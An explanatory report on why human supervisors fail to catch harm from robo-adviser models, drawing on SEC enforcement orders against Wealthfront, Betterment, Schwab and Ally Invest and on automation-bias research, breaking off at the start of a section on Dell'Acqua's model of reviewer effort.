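# Human oversight failures in automated financial advice: why supervisors miss harm done by models

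## What is automated financial advice, and who is meant to oversee it?

Automated financial advice is financial advice that an algorithm produces. A firm that gives it online, with little or no human contact, is called a robo-adviser. Since 2016, the Australian securities regulator, ASIC, has limited the term to advice given "without the direct involvement of a human adviser" in its *RG 255 Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients*. A wider definition also includes advice that an algorithm drafts and a human adviser passes on. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports that robo-advisers managed close to two trillion in assets in 2025, citing the data firm Statista but not stating the currency. Fees are usually below 1%, so people who can't afford a human adviser can still get advice.

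The model consists of the algorithm, its data and its settings. Firms employ supervisors to check the model and its advice. These supervisors are distinct from regulators, the public authorities that check the firm.

### One client, step by step

A hypothetical client is 32, has $50,000 in savings and hopes to buy a house in five years. She signs up with a robo-adviser on her phone and fills in a questionnaire about her age, income and savings, what the money is for, when she needs it, and how she would feel about a loss.

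Every later step depends on these answers, which may well be poor. Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025), in *Investors in the United States*, surveyed 2,861 American investors for the foundation of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Among those under 35, 62% felt they needed to take big risks to reach their goals, but only 15% were willing to take substantial ones. So a firm that asks young investors how much risk they need to take will produce a different portfolio from one that asks how much they are willing to take. Respondents of all ages also answered an average of only 5.3 out of 11 quiz questions on investing correctly, which makes it doubtful that they would all understand a firm's questions about risk as intended.

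Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addressed this problem in 2017 guidance. According to COMPLY's *SEC Issues Regulatory Compliance Guidance for Online Robo Advisers*, a compliance vendor's summary, the staff wanted firms to consider whether their questions gather enough information, whether clients can understand them, and whether anything happens when two answers contradict each other. One suggestion was a pop-up warning. The model also lacks data on anything the questionnaire doesn't cover, such as a large credit-card debt our client might have. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs In on Robo Advisers*, a law firm's summary, says firms should avoid implying that the algorithm considers information from outside the questionnaire when it does not.

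Next the model turns each answer into points, adds them up and places the total in a band. Suppose there are five bands of 20 points each. Our client scores 62, which puts her in band four, with 80% of her money in shares and 20% in bonds. A score of 58 would have put her in band three, with 60% in shares. If shares then fell by 30% and bonds held their value, she would lose $12,000 in band four and $9,000 in band three.

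The scoring rule itself can be bad. If it simply adds up the points, her bold answers about losses make up for the fact that she needs the money in five years. Careful programming won't help, because the program is already doing what the rule requires. Some rules give attitude to risk very little weight. Lambrecht and colleagues cite a study by Scherer and Lehner of a robo-adviser whose recommendations rested mainly on goals and time horizon. In a coding error, by contrast, the rule is sound but the program departs from it. For example, if the form stores her five years as 60 months and the scoring code reads 60 years, she gets the points of someone who has decades to recover from a crash.

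The band determines the portfolio, and everyone in the same band gets the same one, which makes the service cheap. It also means that a fault in one band affects every client in it, whereas a human adviser's misjudgement of a client usually affects only that client. Towler, in *Advisers raise 'systemic mis-selling' risk of simplified advice models*, reports that in an earlier review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), firms said they feared an automated process might make unsuitable recommendations to whole groups of customers.

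People at the firm choose what goes into each portfolio, and a conflict of interest can influence their choice. The firm may prefer its own funds to cheaper ones, or keep more of the portfolio in cash because it earns interest on that cash. Testing the code will not reveal this, because the code does what the firm designed it to do.

Some robo-advisers only recommend a portfolio and leave the client to buy it, while others buy it unless the client objects. Lambrecht and colleagues tested the difference in a ten-week investment experiment with British participants. Some invested alone, some received an algorithm's advice, and some had the algorithm carry out its advice by default but could overrule it. By the last round, about 38% of those investing alone had moved everything into cash, against about 25% of those with advice and 0.4% of those with the default. Compared with no help, the default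 was worth almost £7.50 to participants, on a starting sum of £50. But the algorithm in this experiment was designed to give correct advice. If clients stay with a default because it is the default, they will probably stay with a bad one too, which makes them a weak check on the model.

Rebalancing keeps the portfolio near its target as prices move. Suppose the model trades whenever the proportion of shares drifts more than five percentage points from 80%. Our client starts with $40,000 in shares and $10,000 in bonds. If her shares rise by half, she holds $60,000 in shares out of $70,000, or about 86%, and the model sells $4,000 of them. Someone typed in the five-point threshold. If they had typed 50 instead, no rise in shares could trigger a sale, since a portfolio cannot hold more than 100% in shares. At 0.5, the model would trade very often and run up costs. The program would show no error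 message in either case.

Some firms also try to reduce the client's tax through tax-loss harvesting, in which the model sells an investment that has fallen in value and buys a similar one. If our client paid $10,000 for a fund that is now worth $8,000, selling it gives her a $2,000 loss to set against gains elsewhere. At a tax rate of 15% that saves her $300 this year, but she pays back some or all of it later, because the replacement has a lower purchase price and so a larger taxable gain. US tax law disallows the loss if she buys a "substantially identical" security within 30 days before or after the sale. The model can block such a purchase in her account with the firm, but not in a retirement account she keeps elsewhere, because it has no record of that account. A client is perhaps least likely to notice a fault in this step, since her balance looks the same whether or not the loss counts.

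### The kinds of automated advice, and how many people use them

Our client bought fully automated advice. In hybrid advice, an algorithm drafts the plan and a human adviser can change it or must approve it. The line between the two is blurry in practice; National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update Addressing Advisers Act Obligations* notes that robo-advisers offer "varying levels of human interaction". Some tools sort clients, suggest funds or write up meetings for the adviser, and the client never sees them. Consumers also consult general chatbots such as ChatGPT on their own, and these mostly fall outside financial regulation.

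The figures on robo-adviser use come from commercial sources. Money Management's *Robo-advice gaining traction among young investors* reports a 2025 survey of 5,038 investors with at least $100,000 to invest. One in five used robo-advice. Among Generation Z, the youngest group, 55% did, up from 39% in 2023. Because the survey covered affluent investors, its results do not apply to the general public.

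Hybrid advice is harder to count, because a client who meets an adviser may not know that an algorithm drafted the plan. The number of people who get advice from a human gives a rough upper limit. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA. Advice firms that responded to an FCA survey advise more than 4.1 million clients on around £1 trillion of assets, and the FCA holds data on about 31,000 advisers. If the two counts cover roughly the same firms, each adviser has about 130 clients on average. One person can plausibly know something about that many clients, but a fully automated service can take on far more.

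Advisers have taken up AI tools quickly. MoneyAge's *AI use by advice professionals doubles in past year* cites figures from the consultancy The Lang Cat showing that 60% of UK advice professionals now use AI in their business, up from 29% a year before. In firms with over £1 billion under management, 88% do. This may include a lot of note-taking that doesn't affect recommendations.

For chatbots and other consumer AI there are too many numbers, and they disagree.

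| Who was asked | What they reported | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK consumers who manage their finances, April 2026 | Using AI to help | 16% | Mills |
| UK consumers who review investments, April 2026 | Using AI services | 20% | Mills |
| UK consumers who shopped for pensions or investments in the past year | Using AI | 29% | mallowstreet |
| UK adults, 2025 | Using AI for financial advice in the past year | 56% | ITPro |
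| US investors who manage their own money, June 2026 | Using AI tools to find out about investments | 14% | YouGov |

The 56% comes from Lloyds Banking Group, as reported in ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*, and is older than Mills's 16%. Use can hardly have fallen that much, so the two surveys must have counted different things. The 29%, from mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers*, comes from the same survey of 5,026 people as Mills's figures but seems to rest on a small part of it, since Marchant (2026), in *FCA: One third of consumers using AI for pension advice*, mentions 5% of respondents, or about 250 people. The American figure is from YouGov's *DIY investing* (2026). For the UK, 16% to 20% is the safest estimate. Only 40% of consumers in the Mills survey knew that they would have no formal route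 to compensation if a general chatbot's advice went wrong.

### What the firm owes the client

Advice from a regulated firm must be suitable, meaning it must fit the client's goals, finances and tolerance for risk. In the United States, an investment adviser is also a fiduciary, with a duty of care and a duty of loyalty to the client. The duty of care requires it to find out enough about the client, have a reasonable basis for its advice, and monitor the account if it has agreed to. The duty of loyalty forbids it to put its own interests ahead of the client's. A&O Shearman's *US Securities and Exchange Commission Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin* (2017) explains that robo-advisers are registered under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and have the same obligations as any other registered adviser. UK firms must also give suitable advice, and a rule called the Consumer Duty requires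 them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. These duties fall on the firm, which cannot answer a complaint about our client's 80% in shares by pointing out that a program chose it, so the firm needs people who can tell when the program has chosen badly.

### Who can see a fault, and who can stop it

People in seven roles are supposed to keep a faulty model from harming clients' finances. Firms divide the work differently, and in a small firm one person may hold several roles, but the usual arrangement is as follows.

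| Role | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who builds and changes the model | Code, data, settings and test results; seldom a client | A faulty change, before release |
| Model validator, who tests the model independently of its developers | The version and documents that the developers submit | Approval of that version |
| Adviser | One client's answers and the recommendation; seldom how the model reached it | That one recommendation |
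| Compliance officer, who checks that the firm follows the rules | Policies, samples of advice, complaints | A practice that breaks the rules, often only with a manager's backing |
| Senior manager | Summary reports and whatever staff bring to them | The model itself, and they can pay for a repair |
| Board | Periodic papers on risk and results | A whole line of business |
| Regulator | Filings, inspections and complaints, mostly after the event | The firm, by order or penalty |

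People higher in the table's internal ranks have more authority but see less detail. The developer could find the confusion of months and years in an afternoon but probably cannot suspend a service that thousands of clients use. The senior manager who can suspend it will never read the code. *The Mills Review* defines "meaningful human control" in its glossary as real understanding of a system together with the authority to intervene in it. In most firms no single person has both, so control depends on the people who understand the system getting messages to those who can intervene.

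A validator approves one version of a model, but the model then changes. The law firm Freshfields (2026) highlights the Mills Review's call to move away from checking models only when a firm deploys them, and Mills argues that a single round of assurance is not enough for riskier uses. Compliance officers face a different problem because they learned their trade on human advisers, who write notes, hold meetings and can explain themselves. Fully automated advice has no human adviser, so JD Supra's *SEC Issues Guidance to Robo Advisers* advises firms to design their compliance programmes around the limited human contact.

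A person can oversee a model's output from "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect, as when a hybrid adviser signs off a plan. A human on the loop watches the system run and steps in on exceptions, as when a robo-adviser's staff monitor rebalancing alerts. Mills calls these roles "approver" and "observer" and expects many firms to have moved some way towards the observer role by 2030. An approver sees every case, though perhaps for only a minute, while an observer sees only those that trigger an alert, which a typing error in a setting, like the 50 in place of 5, may not do.

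### Three ways for oversight to fail

In the earlier example, the program read 60 months as 60 years, so the client is in band four when she should be in a cautious portfolio. Her firm employs supervisors, but they did not prevent this. That could happen in three quite different ways.

In one, nobody checked the automated advice after a developer changed the form. The validator had approved the scoring code in January, the developer made the change in March, and no procedure required a second approval. Compliance staff sampled only the advice of the firm's human advisers. Regular checks can also miss faults for a time. The FCA's *Wealth management survey report 2026* (2026) found that wealth managers monitor portfolios at intervals from daily to quarterly. A fault that begins the day after a quarterly check can run for three months before the next one.

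In another case, someone reviews the advice but misses the problem. An adviser at a hybrid firm opens a file that shows a 32-year-old client, a growth portfolio and a paragraph of reasons. The portfolio looks plausible because it suits many clients of that age. The date of the client's house purchase, which would reveal the problem, is on another screen. With 40 files left to review, the adviser approves the advice. Mills names overload, missing information and over-reliance on the model as things that weaken a human check, and all three affect this adviser. Psychologists call such over-reliance automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, instead of checking for oneself.

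A firm may also fail to act on a fault that an employee has noticed. Suppose an analyst reports that an unusual number of house-buyers are in band four. The developers have a release to finish and no manager regards the scoring rule as their responsibility, so the report waits in a queue. Meanwhile, the firm goes on placing new clients in the wrong band, even though one of its employees knows about the fault.

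More frequent checks would have caught the fault in the firm where nobody looked. They would help the tired adviser less, because they would add to the files waiting for review, and they would not help the analyst, who had already found the problem. The same fault can also go unchecked for months, then get a reviewer's approval, and then remain uncorrected after an analyst reports it. To find out which of these failures occurred, an investigator needs to know whether a review took place, what the reviewer had on the screen, and who received the analyst's report.

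## What harm has automated advice done before anyone noticed?

The most detailed public accounts of harm from automated advice are the SEC's enforcement orders. Four of them concern how a robo-adviser handled retail clients' money: Wealthfront in 2018, Schwab in 2022, Betterment in 2023 and Ally Invest in March 2026. All four firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court has tested the facts below. Hedgeable, another robo-adviser, also settled in 2018, but its case concerned misleading comparisons of investment performance, and the SEC did not allege a fault in its model.

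### Tax savings that never arrived

Wealthfront and Betterment both offered tax-loss harvesting, which is selling investments at a loss to reduce tax. Selling a fund at a loss and buying it again within 30 days is called a wash sale. Suppose a model sells a client's fund at a $2,000 loss on 1 March. On 15 March she raises her risk score, and the model rebalances her account by buying the same fund back. Because this is a wash sale, she cannot use the loss this year, and at a tax rate of 15% she misses a $300 saving she expected.

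From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients in a white paper that it "monitors all the accounts it manages for each client" to avoid wash sales. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), the firm had not programmed its software to do so. Rebalancing or a client's own instructions could cause wash sales, which occurred in at least 31% of the accounts that used the firm's tax-loss harvesting service. Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion by 2018, paid a $250,000 penalty.

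The harm was probably smaller than the 31% suggests. The SEC also found that wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. Wealthfront replied that the average client's annual harvesting yield was 5.67% instead of 5.8%, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures*. If yield here means harvested losses as a share of the portfolio, a client with $50,000 could not use about $65 of losses each year, worth roughly $10 in tax, but could still use them in a later year.

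That 2.3% average includes clients who had no wash sales. If all the affected losses were in 31% of accounts, and those accounts were of average size, their owners lost the immediate use of about 7% of their harvested losses. This estimate is rough because the SEC's two figures cover different periods, and the 2.3% includes seven months after the white paper's claim stopped being false.

The SEC does not explain in the order how it learned of the problem. It said that its examiners assisted the investigation, and it described the Wealthfront and Hedgeable cases as its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers (SEC, 2018). Wealthfront had no adequate written procedure for checking that the white paper matched what the software did, which helps explain why nobody inside the firm caught the problem. Someone had to read the white paper and the code together to find the fault. A tester who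 compared the program with its own specification might have found nothing wrong, since the program permitted wash sales in some circumstances.

In January 2016, Betterment ran into limits on how much trading it could handle for clients, so it split them into two groups and scanned each group's accounts for losses on alternate trading days instead of every day. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) records that Betterment did not analyse at the time what this might cost clients, and did not tell them about the change. Some of its marketing still described daily scans for more than three years. Whenever the service made a trade, the client got an email saying that it worked for them "every day". Betterment returned to daily scanning on 24 April 2019.

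A second problem came from a precaution against wash sales. From September 2017, a client could hold a Betterment portfolio alongside one from an outside manager, and both might contain the same fund. If the model sold the fund at a loss in one portfolio and bought it in the other, the client could lose the tax benefit. Betterment therefore blocked tax-loss harvesting in some asset classes where the portfolios overlapped. The precaution was reasonable, but Betterment did not tell clients who combined portfolios that they might get fewer harvests. One disclosure even suggested that harvesting would continue as normal in accounts that used Betterment's own strategy.

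Two coding errors also switched harvesting off for clients who had switched it on. One stopped two client databases from working together properly and affected at least 150 accounts from April 2016 to January 2019. The other affected more than 600 joint trust accounts from November 2015 to the end of June 2018.

The SEC gives a loss for each kind of fault, and dividing it by the number of accounts gives a rough average.

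| What went wrong at Betterment | Dates | Accounts or clients that lost | Tax benefits lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans on alternate days, described as daily | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Undisclosed limits for clients with two kinds of portfolio | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | About $1 million | About $310 |
| Two coding errors | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | About $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

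Across all the faults, over 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million, an average of about $160 each, though few clients lost that amount. ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment to Pay $9M SEC Fine for Tax Loss Harvesting Misstatements* (2023) reported that Betterment expected the median payout to be under $100, which fits a pattern of many small losses and a few hundred large ones. According to PLANADVISER, the firm also said the problem involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested since 2014. Even if that is true, it may not reassure clients whose trust accounts the model never scanned.

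Press accounts differ from the SEC order in places. Financial Planning's *Robo-advisor Betterment settles with SEC for $9 million for overpromising tax strategies* puts the cost of the coding errors at $1 million. The order puts it at $1.1 million, and the three amounts add up to $4 million only with that figure.

Betterment learned of both coding errors because someone outside the firm asked a question. In June 2018 a client's inquiry led it to the trust-account error. Betterment fixed the code shortly afterwards but wrongly concluded that the error had not hurt anyone, so it neither told nor compensated the other clients. In January 2019 an inquiry from an outside adviser whose clients used the platform led Betterment to the database error. By then that error had run for nearly three years, yet Betterment's emails to clients mentioned only missed opportunities in 2018. It credited some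 clients with about $28,600 in total and did nothing about the two earlier years.

The same adviser had asked about the level of harvesting in its clients' accounts, and those clients received about $9,000 in credits for the overlap problem. Other clients with the same problem received nothing. An SEC examination of Betterment led to the investigation (SEC, 2023), and the company paid a $9 million penalty into a fund for harmed clients.

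From July 2017, Betterment's policy on algorithms required the chief compliance officer or a designee to evaluate whether software changes called for new disclosures. This review should have caught the false claim about daily scans. But the firm had changed its scanning 18 months before the requirement began, and the inaccurate claims remained for another 21 months. The SEC found that until April 2021 the firm lacked adequate procedures to ensure that the compliance staff who reviewed disclosures communicated with the engineers who changed the algorithms.

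From March 2016 to October 2017, Betterment also lacked an accurate record of which clients had turned on tax-loss harvesting. An employee with a reliable list could have compared it with the accounts the software was scanning, and would probably have found both coding errors in the first week.

### Why the clients did not notice

Suppose a client paid $10,000 for a fund that is worth $9,400 on Tuesday and $10,050 on Wednesday. A scan on Tuesday would find a $600 loss, which could save her $90 in tax at a 15% rate. If the model scans her account only on Monday and Wednesday, it finds nothing to sell. Her balance on Wednesday evening is about the same either way, and nothing in the account records the missed $90 tax saving.

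Betterment emailed clients when harvesting led to a trade, so a client would get no email if a harvest was missed or if the market was calm. To tell which had happened, she would need the fund's daily prices, the dates of the scans and the rule for deciding when a loss is large enough to harvest. Few people would do that work to recover $76 spread over three years. Much more was at stake in the trust accounts, yet that error had run for more than two and a half years when a client's question exposed it.

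The outside adviser was better placed than any single client to notice the missing tax-loss harvests, because someone who looks after several accounts on the same platform can see when one has had none and similar accounts have had several. Betterment's own staff could have made the same comparison across every account on the platform.

The loss is also hard to define, because a client usually pays back part of the tax saving later. The SEC therefore refers to lost "potential tax benefits". A client who sold everything soon afterwards might have lost very little.

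Clients can see other kinds of harm at once. The app Hello Digit used an algorithm to decide how much a customer could afford to save and moved that amount out of her current account. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, found in *Hello Digit, LLC* that the tool routinely caused overdrafts, although the firm had offered a "no overdraft guarantee". An overdraft charge appears on the customer's bank statement and gives her a reason to complain. Yet seeing the harm did not ensure that customers got their money back, since the regulator also accused the firm of breaking its promises to make amends. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022) reports a penalty of $2.7 million and at least $68,145 in redress. Hello Digit sold a savings tool and not investment advice, but the comparison suggests that a firm cannot treat an absence of complaints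 as evidence that its model works, because complaints depend on whether clients can see what went wrong.

### Cash allocations that worked as designed

In the Schwab and Ally Invest cases, the software did what the firm intended. Both firms advertised a robo-adviser with no advisory fee, kept a large share of each portfolio in cash, and had affiliated companies that made money from that cash.

Schwab's robo-adviser portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash from March 2015 to November 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash, but Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's director of enforcement,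 said it was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money for the same amount of risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

The three Schwab companies in the case agreed to pay $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in forfeited profit and interest. The headline of that InvestmentNews article calls the whole sum a fine. Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* gives a slightly different total and quotes Schwab as saying that it had addressed the matters years earlier and had designed the service to give competitive returns and help clients weather volatile markets.

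Ally Invest put 30% of every "Cash-Enhanced" account in cash. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), an unaffiliated broker held the cash and deposited it at several banks, including one in Ally's group that earned interest by lending it. The banks paid the broker interest, and the broker passed part of it to Ally's affiliated broker-dealer as a rebate. This income made up for at least some of the revenue that Ally Invest lost by charging no advisory fee, and the SEC found that the firm chose 30% partly for that reason.

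Clients knew that 30% of the account was held in cash, but Ally Invest did not tell them about this motive from September 2019 until August 2025. It advertised the cash as a buffer against risk. For three of those years it also said that it managed portfolios using Modern Portfolio Theory, a standard method for balancing risk against return, but it applied the method only to the other 70%. Until September 2022 the firm recommended this account by default to anyone opening a robo-adviser account. It paid a $500,000 penalty.

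Whether the cash hurt anyone depends on what markets did. With $50,000 in such an account, our client holds $15,000 in cash. If the investments earn 6% in a year and the cash earns 1%, she makes $750 less than if she had invested everything. That is 1.5% of her account, more than most robo-advisers charge in fees. But if the investments fall by 20%, the cash saves her from losing another $3,000. A nervous client might even choose to hold 30% in cash knowing the firm's motive.

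The SEC did not quantify any loss to Ally's clients, and its order contains no finding of investor harm, according to the law firm Manatt's commentary, *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors*. The evidence of harm is much stronger against Schwab, because Schwab had done the analysis itself.

A supervisor can find coding errors like Betterment's by comparing the program's output with what its makers intended. That comparison would not reveal the harm in these cases, because the design itself was harmful. A validator who tested Ally's model would have confirmed that each account held 30% in cash, as the specification required.

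The people who set the percentage knew why they had chosen it, so a reviewer had nothing to detect. The failure was in disclosure and incentives. To prevent it, a firm needs someone who asks why the figure is 30%, can get an honest answer, and can insist that the firm tell clients or change the allocation. The SEC does not say whether anyone at Ally Invest tried to do this. It charged no individuals and brought no charge over compliance procedures, according to Mondaq's *SEC Charges Investment Adviser For Alleged Conflicts Disclosure Failures*.

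Some faults fall between an error and a harmful design. Betterment's engineers meant the program to scan on alternate days, and it did, but nobody had worked out what this would cost clients. The limits on clients with two kinds of portfolio were also deliberate. These two decisions account for about $2.9 million of the $4 million. The remaining $1.1 million came from code that did something nobody wanted. So for most of the money in the case, at least one person at the firm already knew what the software was doing. The firm lacked someone who connected that knowledge with the clients' losses and with the marketing.

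### Cases outside the United States

Regulators elsewhere have published less about faulty advice models, and in less detail. In Australia, the firm Lime FS closed two online advice tools in 2019 after the regulator, ASIC, raised concerns (*Lime FS Pty Ltd agrees to shut down digital advice tools*). The tools advised on subjects including life insurance, tax and retirement savings. According to SMS Magazine, ASIC had reviewed a sample of client files and worried that the tools did not ask enough about clients' finances and goals. Some of the advice conflicted with what the client wanted, or with other advice from the same tool.

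nestegg's *Robo advice not quite right* adds that ASIC also questioned the firm's ability to monitor the advice. Contradictory recommendations are about the easiest fault for a reviewer to spot, since both are in the client's file and no knowledge of the code is necessary. If the regulator could find them in a sample, the firm probably could have too. The published accounts do not include the number of clients who received such advice or an estimate of what they lost.

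A more recent Australian case involved a fund rather than an advice model, but it concerned the same kind of questionnaire. Prihartono (2026), in *ASIC Watch*, reports that the Federal Court ordered Australian Unity Funds Management to pay A$7.125 million for letting 233 unsuitable investors into one of its funds. The firm had not required 89 of them to fill in a questionnaire. The other 144 had filled one in, and the firm accepted their money even though their answers suggested that the fund was wrong for them. The court attributed the failures to a project manager who lacked appropriate training.

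Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported in October 2026 that the UK's FCA had detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expected it to respond with supervision and enforcement. The finding covers financial services generally, and a detected failing does not prove that a client lost money. It does suggest that the small number of enforcement cases is a poor guide to how many firms have problems.

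### What enforcement cases cannot show

A fault enters the enforcement record only if somebody notices it, a regulator hears of it, and the regulator thinks the case is winnable and worth bringing. The four American cases would imply about eight harmful faults in total if regulators uncover half of them, and about 200 if they uncover one in fifty. The orders contain no evidence about which estimate is closer.

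Harm like Betterment's is probably underrepresented because it is hard for clients to see. Both of Betterment's coding errors were found through an inquiry, and similar errors may well be continuing elsewhere because nobody has asked about them. Regulators can also look for errors without a complaint, as SEC examiners did in their review of robo-advisers published in 2021, but they cannot examine every firm's model in detail.

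The record also depends on the legal grounds the SEC uses to bring cases. All four American cases concern what the firm told its clients. According to *SEC settles charges with robo-adviser for disclosure-based breach of fiduciary duty*, a commentary by another law firm, Stradley Ronon, the same is true of all but one of the fiduciary cases the SEC has brought under its current chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC could in principle bring more cases under the duty of care, which concerns the quality of the advice. As long as it rarely does, a robo-adviser that accurately describes a poor model is unlikely to appear in the record, even if its clients lose more than Betterment's did.

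The penalties don't measure harm either. Betterment paid $9 million in a case involving about $4 million in losses, while Ally Invest paid $500,000 without any finding of loss. The retail cases also leave out harm to professional investors, such as the clients of the hedge-fund manager Two Sigma. Two Sigma's staff knew that its models had weaknesses.

Orders can come years after the conduct begins. Schwab's came more than three and a half years after the conduct ended, and Betterment's came four years after the company returned to daily scanning. Ally's came only seven months after the conduct ended, but the conduct had lasted almost six years. A fault introduced in 2025 might not appear in an order until the end of the decade, so the absence of cases about newer AI tools is weak evidence that those tools are safe.

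The record could also make oversight look worse than it is. If a validator at another firm caught an error like the one in Betterment's trust accounts before release, no client would lose money and the SEC would have no reason to issue an order. Firms rarely publish the faults they catch, and without knowing how many they catch, or how many models are in use, nobody can work out how often supervisors fail. The cases also don't allow a comparison with human advisers, whose mistakes tend to affect one client at a time and may be even less likely to reach a regulator.

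## Why do reviewers accept a model's wrong output?

Experiments record what a reviewer saw when she approved bad advice, which enforcement orders rarely do. Most of these experiments took place outside finance, but they offer the best account of why people fail to correct a machine. Psychologists distinguish two errors caused by automation bias. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when an adviser approves the growth portfolio that a model drafted for a client who needs her money in five years. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Staff who watch for rebalancing alerts make this error if they never check an account that gets no alert because someone typed its threshold as 50 instead of 5.

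### The cockpit experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

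The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and its recommendations for another six contradicted the map or gauges. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that had no prompt, compared with 3% for students without the aid. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong recommendations. Only one of them followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six. The result for missed events is the stronger evidence because both groups faced the same six events. The 65% has no comparison figure because students without the aid could not follow its bad advice.

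Even so, the students with the aid did better overall.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong recommendation | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 (by subtraction) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed, a gain of 0.13 per working event and a loss of 0.52 per failed one. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about 20% of events. This estimate treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in financial advice one bad plan can cost a client far more than a good one saves.

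The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported Skitka's explanations. People tend to choose whatever takes the least mental effort, and some defer to a computer as an authority. They also work less hard in a group than alone, and may treat the computer as another member of the group. Students who felt that the aid reduced their responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they reported that feeling afterwards, and some may have been excusing a poor performance.

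Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulated flight, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, according to Aviation Today. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. So a firm that asks its advisers whether they check the model's drafts may learn only what the advisers think they should do.

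Skitka tested whether adding a second person reduces these errors, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. The pairs followed about as many wrong recommendations and missed about as many unannounced events as the students working alone. The second student also had arithmetic problems to do, much as a second reviewer in a firm has other work. Telling students that they must verify the aid's recommendations made no clear difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who first learned about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong recommendations (2.6 out of six, against 3.8 with the ordinary instructions), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

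### Why monitoring is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. She cited earlier research in which even motivated observers could not keep up effective attention for much more than half an hour when little was happening. People also lose skills they don't use, so the person who has to take over is out of practice.

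Bainbridge also described a problem that more effort would not solve. An organisation installs an automatic system because it makes some decisions better than a person can, then asks a person to judge whether those decisions are right. An adviser who cannot reproduce the model's calculation can only check whether the result looks acceptable, and the house-buyer's growth portfolio would pass that check. Bainbridge's paper was about industrial plants and aircraft and made an argument rather than reporting an experiment, but it describes hybrid advice fairly well.

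A later account centres on attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and research on complacency, here meaning poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed for their attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not eliminate it. If attention is limited, it makes sense to take some away from a system that has been reliable and give it to a task that will go wrong without it. The adviser with 40 files left to review is also shifting attention away from a system that is usually right, and on most files this does no harm.

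The cockpit experiment only partly fits this account. Its joystick task competed with the gauges for attention throughout. But if students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have followed the target better than students without the aid, and Skitka found no significant difference. Perhaps they didn't use the freed attention for either task.

Recent reviews consider causes of automation bias beyond the individual user. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita) examines the user, the technical design and the organisation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes technical, psychological, social and normative causes that can interact, which makes the bias hard to combat. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the bias is hard to prove in a particular case, because nobody may be able to establish what the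 right decision was. This is a serious problem in financial advice, where two competent advisers might put the same client in different bands.

### When a better model makes checking less worthwhile

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua proposed a mechanism that could lead reviewers to accept wrong output even when they are neither tired nor deferential. The paper assumes that a reviewer can either accept the model's output or spend effort to find the right answer with certainty. She makes the effort only if the model is likely enough to be wrong to justify it.

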